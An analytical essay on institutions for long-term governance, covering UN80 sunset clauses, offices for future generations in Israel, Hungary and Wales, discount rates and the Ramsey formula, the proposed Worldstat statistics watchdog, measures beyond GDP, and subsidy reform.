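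| | The Commission's sunset clauses | The UN80 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Before the end of each term | A review clause in every new or renewed mandate, preferably with reviews every three to five years |
| Expiry date | In every case | Only "as appropriate" |
| If members take no decision | The body closes | The mandate continues, unless its own text sets an end |
| Existing institutions | Included, in the broader versions of the proposal | Mandates that create institutions are exempt unless members agree otherwise |

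ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, calls the optional expiry provisions "sunset clauses", but most mandates still continue by default. The resolution also exempts mandates in the UN Charter and those concerning current threats to peace. The review may therefore end redundant reports, but it probably won't close the offices that write them.

Guterres has until the end of December 2026, when his term also ends, to list mandates that are inactive, duplicated or complete. A working group of member states must finish its part by 30 April 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026), governments must choose whether UN80 "becomes implementation or a filing exercise".

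Guterres also proposed closing UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV that the commissioner Peter Piot once led, by the end of 2026. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that the programme's board refused. The decision of 26 October was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), and keeps the programme's mandate but makes the organisation smaller. In November, southern African health ministers still warned that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS as a public health threat by 2030 (UNAIDS, 2026).

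A sunset clause would probably not have changed the outcome, because a board that unanimously refuses to close a programme would also have voted to renew it. Whether a programme ends or continues by default matters most when members are divided.

### "Decades, not Days"

The independent, accountable bodies that the Commission wanted under this heading would be "insulated from day-to-day governing", as Lamy and Goldin put it. In Marien's summary, they would also be free from the pressure of round-the-clock news and would systematically review long-term issues. (A companion proposal, Open up Politics, was to build on the Open Government Platform, software for publishing government data that India and the United States had developed.)

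The case for such bodies still applies, as United Nations University (2026) continues to describe governments as biased towards the short term. But being "independent" is in tension with being "accountable", and the Commission's short description could fit several quite different arrangements.

A government can delegate a decision to an independent body, as it does when a central bank sets interest rates. This works best when parliament can set a clear goal, such as 2 percent inflation, and see within a few years whether the bank has met it. Few long-term problems meet these conditions. For example, nobody can check in 2030 whether a nuclear waste store will hold for a thousand years.

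Alternatively, the law can leave a decision with politicians but limit their options. Germany's constitution has restricted government borrowing since 2009, which protects later taxpayers from debt. But critics blamed the limit for neglected railways and bridges, which also burden later generations, and parliament loosened it in 2025.

An advocate for future people has a more modest role. They might comment on bills, investigate complaints or publish advice, but elected politicians still make the decisions.

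The Commission did not clearly ask for an advocate for future generations. According to Marien, the report's discussion of short-termism mentioned the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future and a World Future Council proposal for an international ombudsperson. None of the report's fifteen proposals would create such an office. Lamy was more favourable at the launch. Hanton reported that he called a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations a good idea if it meant "increased visibility of the issues and less bureaucracy". Any new office would find it hard to reduce bureaucracy, and governments had dropped the idea from the final text of the Rio+20 summit a year earlier.

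### Israel, Hungary and Wales

Several countries have tried national offices of this kind, with very different results.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started work | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 |
| Main powers | Demand information from the government; comment on bills, with time to prepare an opinion | Investigate complaints; comment on bills; seek a halt to environmental damage | Advise and review public bodies, which must respond publicly to recommendations |
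| What happened | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and repealed the law in 2010 | Became a deputy post under a general ombudsman in 2012, with less independent power | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |

The Israeli commissioner had no veto but could delay a bill by using the right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which gave the office some bargaining power. Members of parliament complained that the office cost too much and interfered too much in their work. In Hungary, the government merged all the specialist ombudsmen when it introduced a new constitution, so the change was not aimed only at the ombudsman for future generations.

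The Welsh office has a firmer legal basis. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for the country and requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Wales therefore has a legal duty as well as an advocate, although the duty is general and hard to enforce in court.

The best-known test was a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it even though a planning inspector had recommended approval. Drakeford cited the cost but said he would have refused on environmental grounds anyway. Howe's arguments may have helped, but it is hard to know how much, because many environmental groups made similar ones.

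Three cases are too few to establish whether being weak helps these offices survive. The Israeli case fits that idea, but the Hungarian one is ambiguous. The cases do show that a parliament can remove such an office about as easily as it can create one.

### The UN Declaration

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. In the Declaration, which is not legally binding, they promised to consider the interests of people not yet born when making decisions. They also took note of Guterres's proposal for a special envoy for future generations, which is close to the small but visible office that Lamy had in mind. They scheduled a high-level meeting to review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

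The School of International Futures (2024) produced a handbook to help governments carry out the Declaration. In the foreword, Howe and Cat Tully called the Declaration a "truly transformative moment" but stressed the need for practical action. Such action is needed because a government that does nothing before 2028 faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The principles for the UN80 review mention the "needs and interests of future generations", so at least the language has spread to other UN work.

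### Who can speak for the unborn?

Unlike voters, people who do not yet exist cannot choose, correct or vote out the person who represents them, so a commissioner could present personal opinions as the wishes of future generations. FDSD's *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations*, written as the Welsh law neared completion, acknowledges that many people see such independent offices as anti-democratic because they take power away from parliaments, but argues that there are good democratic reasons for having one.

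One such reason is that today's decisions affect future people, who have no vote, so a parliament that hears only from present voters leaves out some of the people with the most at stake. Democracies already accept guardians for small children, who also cannot choose or dismiss the people who represent them. The comparison is imperfect because a court can check on a child's guardian and the child can complain later, whereas future people can complain only long after the commissioner has left office.

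A more practical reply is that parliament appoints the advocate, pays for the office and can abolish it, as Israel's parliament did. This control addresses the worry about unaccountable power, but it makes the advocate answerable to the same short-term politics that the office is meant to correct.

*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, lists the difficulty of determining future people's precise interests as one cause of short-termism. Some interests, such as clean water and a tolerable climate, are safe to assume, but others conflict. An opponent of the Newport motorway could argue that later generations need lower emissions, while a supporter could argue that they need jobs and good transport. An advocate for future generations can ensure that ministers hear the first argument, but has no special authority to decide between the two. This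 is a good reason to give such offices the power to demand information and a public answer, but to leave the decision with people whom voters can remove.

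## Discounting, statistics and measures beyond GDP

When a government builds a sea wall, it pays now for benefits that go largely to people who are not yet born. To compare the two, officials use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they scale down future costs and benefits. In *Now for the Long Term*, the Commission argued that people should not count for less "simply because they are born tomorrow and not today". This objection does not cover other reasons for discounting.

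### The Ramsey formula

Economists often separate these reasons with a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and δ is pure time preference, the part that discounts future welfare only because it comes later. The other term, ηg, accounts for changes in wealth, where g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound adds half as much to the welfare of someone who consumes twice as much.

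The Commission objects only to δ. Suppose a flood will cause a loss of £1,000,000 in 100 years. Before any growth term is included, that loss counts as about £905,000 today at δ = 0.1 percent (£1,000,000 / 1.001^100) and about £226,000 at δ = 1.5 percent.

But an official who sets δ at zero can also arrive at £226,000. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year and η is 1, people in 100 years will be more than four times as rich, so losing a pound will hurt them less than a quarter as much as it hurts people today. The same reasoning applies to rich people alive today, so it does not discriminate by date of birth, and the Commission's wording does not rule it out.

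| Value today of a £1,000,000 loss in 100 years | No growth term | Growth term of 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 percent | £905,000 | £204,000 |
| δ = 1.5 percent | £226,000 | £52,000 |

If a disaster left later generations poorer than people today, g would be negative, and the growth term would give their losses more weight.

### Stern's case and two replies

Nicholas Stern, one of the commissioners, had made the best-known case for a very low δ in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. He argued that being born later is no ethical reason for a person's welfare to count for less. He set δ at 0.1 percent rather than zero to allow for the small chance each year that a catastrophe wipes out humanity. On this reading, the £905,000 is the original million multiplied by the 90.5 percent chance that anyone will be alive to bear the loss. With η at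 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, Stern's discount rate came to 1.4 percent, low enough to justify large and early cuts in emissions.

William Nordhaus, the economist who later proposed the climate club, replied that the discount rate should match what other investments earn. Suppose flood defences return 1.4 percent a year and ordinary investments return 5 percent. After a century, £1 million spent on flood defences has produced about £4 million of benefits, while the same sum invested elsewhere has grown to about £130 million, which later generations would presumably prefer.

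This works only if somebody invests the money and leaves it alone for a century, and a government that decides against a sea wall does not usually set up a fund instead. Money may also be a poor substitute for a coastline. The choice of market rate matters too. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury (Freeman and Groom, 2026), lists yields of 1.7 to 2.2 percent above inflation on British government bonds with 10 to 40 years to run. These safe returns are much closer to Stern's rate than to 5 percent.

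Another economist, Partha Dasgupta, objected that a near-zero δ can require people today to save an absurd share of their income. Imagine an economy where all income comes from capital, which earns 4 percent a year. The Ramsey formula, rearranged, gives the best growth rate of consumption as (r − δ)/η. With δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, that is 3.9 percent. For capital worth 100 to grow by 3.9 a year, people must save 3.9 of the 4 they earn, or 97.5 percent of their income. The present generation, though poorer than all later ones, would have only 2.5 percent of its income to live on.

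One can avoid this result without raising δ. If η is 2, the saving rate falls to about 49 percent. New technology has a larger effect, because it makes later people richer whether or not anyone saves for them. If capital earns only 30 percent of national income and technology raises incomes by 1.5 percent a year, the best long-run saving rate with Stern's δ and η is about 28 percent, which is high but not absurd. So Dasgupta's objection shows that one can't choose δ in isolation, but it isn't a reason to count later people for less.

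### British and American practice

Britain has used a version of the Ramsey formula since 2003. Until this year the headline rate was 3.5 percent: 0.5 for δ, 2 for growth and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. HM Treasury used 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that.

Freeman and Groom recommended a headline rate of 3 percent. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for possible rare economic disasters. Together with δ, this gave 1.875 percent. They rounded it to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project. They also proposed 1.5 percent for projects that pay off most in a crisis, such as preparing for pandemics. According to the University of York (2026), the government has since lowered the headline rate to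 3 percent. The Treasury published its formal response on 28 October.

The change helps future generations, but not for the Commission's reason, because δ stayed at 0.5 percent. That rate alone reduces the weight of a loss in 100 years by nearly 40 percent. Freeman and Groom acknowledged that some views of welfare put δ at zero, but said good evidence on what society prefers is scarce. They recommended that officials stop testing very long projects with δ at zero and instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Whether this better protects future generations depends on whether ministers have that discussion.

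The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the White House budget office told agencies to use a 2 percent discount rate when they assess regulations. It rescinded this guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, agencies must report results at both 3 and 7 percent, and may add a lower rate when effects span generations. In April 2025 the budget director, Russell Vought, also reinstated the 1992 guidance for federal spending programmes, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

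| Official rate | Value today of a loss of 1,000,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Britain, old schedule (3.5 percent, falling to 2.5) | 51,000 |
| Britain, Freeman and Groom's schedule (3 percent, falling to 2.25) | 78,000 |
| US, 2023 guidance (2 percent throughout) | 138,000 |
| US, 2003 guidance (3 percent) | 52,000 |
| US, 2003 guidance (7 percent) | 1,150 |

At 7 percent, almost nothing that happens a century from now can affect a decision. The rate already affects projects meant to limit disasters. In a 2026 webinar, the engineering firm Michael Baker International warned applicants for federal grants, including those planning flood protection, that the rate was back at 7 percent and that they would have to show "stronger, more immediate benefits". The US rates come mainly from returns on investments, with no separate figure for δ, so American officials can discount later generations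 heavily without stating that those generations count for less.

### Worldstat

Whatever discount rate they use, officials need reliable figures for growth, deaths and damage, which many countries lack. In HuffPost's *Time to Make The Numbers Count*, the Commission said that household surveys had reportedly become rarer in Africa, which makes it hard to measure or explain inequality. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz, who was invited to a meeting on Worldstat in Oxford in May 2014, thought that education data were much worse than population data, according to his research institute, IIASA (2014).

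The Commission wanted Worldstat to check the quality of the world's statistics, assess those who produce influential figures, "regulate misuse" and improve data collection. The UN Statistical Commission would go on setting standards, and Worldstat would check whether countries followed them. The HuffPost article suggested a budget on the scale of Eurostat's. Eurostat is the European Union's statistical office and has hundreds of staff.

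Worldstat could have regulated governments only if they had granted it power over themselves. The working group that developed the idea dropped the regulatory role. Swanson and Badiee, of Open Data Watch, describe the group's revised plan for an "independent watchdog" that would expose political interference and bad practice but could not forbid anything. The watchdog's authority would rest on its independence and scientific standards.

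A watchdog like Worldstat would probably have helped more with careless errors in statistics than with deliberate misreporting. Argentina's government understated inflation from 2007 and later fined private economists who published higher estimates. An international body would have been safe from those fines. But the International Monetary Fund, whose members must supply accurate data, censured Argentina in 2013 without Worldstat's help, and a country that ignores its own economists and the Fund might well ignore Worldstat too.

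The working group planned to staff Worldstat with a manager, three or four technical staff, one or two IT staff, some administrative support and three or four consultants. It estimated that checking the statistics of nearly 200 countries would cost $2.7 to $4.0 million over the first three years, or roughly $1 million a year. In autumn 2015 it was still looking for a host and funding, and intended to review progress that October. There is no sign that it found either, and Worldstat seems never to have opened.

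More recently, in *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP asked governments to strengthen the legal mandates of their statistical offices, and wanted academics and civil society to provide independent monitoring. This would not require a new institution, but nobody would have a duty to check a particular country's figures.

### The long-term impact index and company "health"

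The Commission hoped that Worldstat would supply data for its long-term impact index, which was to cover countries, companies and international bodies. Lamy and Goldin wanted the index to track resilience, inclusiveness and sustainability. The executive summary does not name any indicators, and a single set seems unlikely to suit a country like Brazil, a carmaker and the World Health Organization equally well.

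The Oxford Martin School narrowed the idea when adopting it as one of its four priorities. After a meeting with the head of the OECD, the School and the OECD discussed an index of countries' commitment to governing for the long term. Commitment is easier to fake than results, but it is also easier to rate, because a country's climate law can be checked today and its effects may take decades to appear. In October 2014 the two organisations were still working out the scope and method, and no joint index seems to have followed.

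Even with perfect data, a ranking depends on how much weight each indicator gets. If an index scores two countries on climate policy and schooling, the weights can determine which country ranks higher.

| | Climate policy | Schooling | Equal weights | 30 percent climate, 70 percent schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Country B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57 |

Country A ranks first with equal weights, and Country B ranks first if schooling counts for more, so the choice of weights alone can change the ranking. The UN group calls equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Index makers can instead set the weights by asking experts, surveying the public or working out which conditions go with higher life satisfaction, but these methods can also give different rankings. An index may still be useful if its makers publish the separate scores, because Country A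 can then see that its schools are the problem.

The Commission proposed considering the long-term "health" of listed companies alongside their profit, though its executive summary did not explain how to assess it. A year's profit can hide damage to a company's future. A company that cuts $10 million from research usually reports $10 million more profit before tax that year, because accounting rules treat most research spending as an immediate cost. The damage appears years later, when the company has no new products. Investors would be able to notice the problem sooner if they had figures on research, staff training and maintenance.

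Managers could also learn to manipulate these figures, for example by relabelling ordinary work as research. Less frequent profit reports might also help. In October 2013, the same month as the Commission's report, the EU stopped requiring listed companies to publish quarterly statements. That law was already well under way, so the report didn't prompt it. Companies can still report every quarter if their investors want it.

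### Measures beyond GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period, is the dominant national measure. In its executive summary, the Commission doesn't mention GDP and asks only for better indicators in general. The later UN work deals with the same gap, but it should not be presented as one of the Commission's proposals.

GDP measures production and was not designed to measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US estimates of national income, warned Congress about this in 1934 (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*, 2026). GDP leaves out most unpaid care at home, does not show who receives the income, and does not subtract the natural resources a country uses up. If a country cuts down a forest and sells the timber for $1 billion, its GDP rises by up to $1 billion, with no deduction for the lost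 trees. The UN group gives the example of Eastern Africa, where GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 while an index of how much of the original biodiversity survives fell from 73 to 68 percent.

The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, after member states asked for it in the Pact for the Future. It proposed 31 indicators to complement GDP, nearly half of them from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals. Most measure present conditions, such as healthy life expectancy, loneliness and the wealth of the richest 1 percent. Six measure what a society is passing on: its buildings and equipment, its natural assets, the health and occupation of its people, and their trust in each other and in the civil service.

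These six are the closest to the Commission's concerns, and also among the least developed. The group says they need more work, and many statistical offices lack the expertise to value soil or water. Adding the different kinds of capital together is also risky, because new roads could hide the loss of a forest. The group therefore included separate indicators for greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity.

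Its members could not agree on a single headline number. One option was to adjust household income for inequality, so that a country more unequal than the global median gets a lower score. Another would also lower the score for poor health or a bad environment, but nobody has yet worked out suitable weights for these factors. Governments disagree too. In September 2026, after more than 160 submissions, a UN paper recorded that some wanted no headline number, some a few, and others one composite index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026).

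Without a headline number, the 31 indicators struggle to compete with GDP, which journalists can report as one figure every quarter. Several of the indicators are also published two to four years late. Sabina Alkire, who directs a poverty research centre at Oxford, argues in *How should we measure progress in the 21st century?* (2026) that people "very wrongly" leave data until last, and that a short yearly household survey would make a global measure of well-being possible. More than a decade after the Commission proposed Worldstat, missing data are still the main practical obstacle. But some countries can start now. Mexico, for example, has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

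### Subsidies for fuel and farming

The Commission's plan to redirect harmful fuel and farm subsidies to the poor involves much larger sums. These subsidies favour the present over the future because they make fuel cheaper for today's drivers and add to the damage people will suffer later.

The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent $1.3 trillion in 2022 on keeping fossil fuel prices below supply cost. Energy prices peaked that year, and the figure has since fallen. The Fund's better-known total of $7 trillion also includes untaxed harm from pollution and climate change, which is real but is not money that governments could hand out. For farming, the OECD counted about $840 billion of support a year in 54 countries from 2021 to 2023. Roughly two fifths came from consumers, who paid higher prices because of tariffs and similar measures. Ending those measures would make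 food cheaper but would not free up money for cash payments.

Where a subsidy comes out of the budget, redirecting it can greatly help the poor. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year subsidising petrol, and the poorest fifth of households, who buy little of it, get $1 billion of the benefit. The government could abolish the subsidy, pay these households $2 billion in cash and save $8 billion. They would get twice as much support, and everyone would have a reason to use less petrol.

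But the other four fifths of households would lose $9 billion, and they have most of the votes, so the objection about political incentives in Patrick's CFR review is hardest to answer here. Later events in India, the example he used, support him. In 2020 India's parliament passed three laws to open up farm markets. The laws did not abolish any subsidy, but many farmers feared that guaranteed prices would be abolished next. They protested around Delhi for a year, and parliament repealed the laws in November 2021.

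Iran found a partial solution in December 2010, when it sharply raised fuel and bread prices but offered cash to nearly every household. It put the first payments into people's bank accounts before prices rose, so they could see what they would gain. The reform went through without the mass protests many had expected, but the payments left little money for anything else, and inflation soon reduced their value. The Commission's plan to pay only the poor would be cheaper and fairer, but it would leave more voters worse off.
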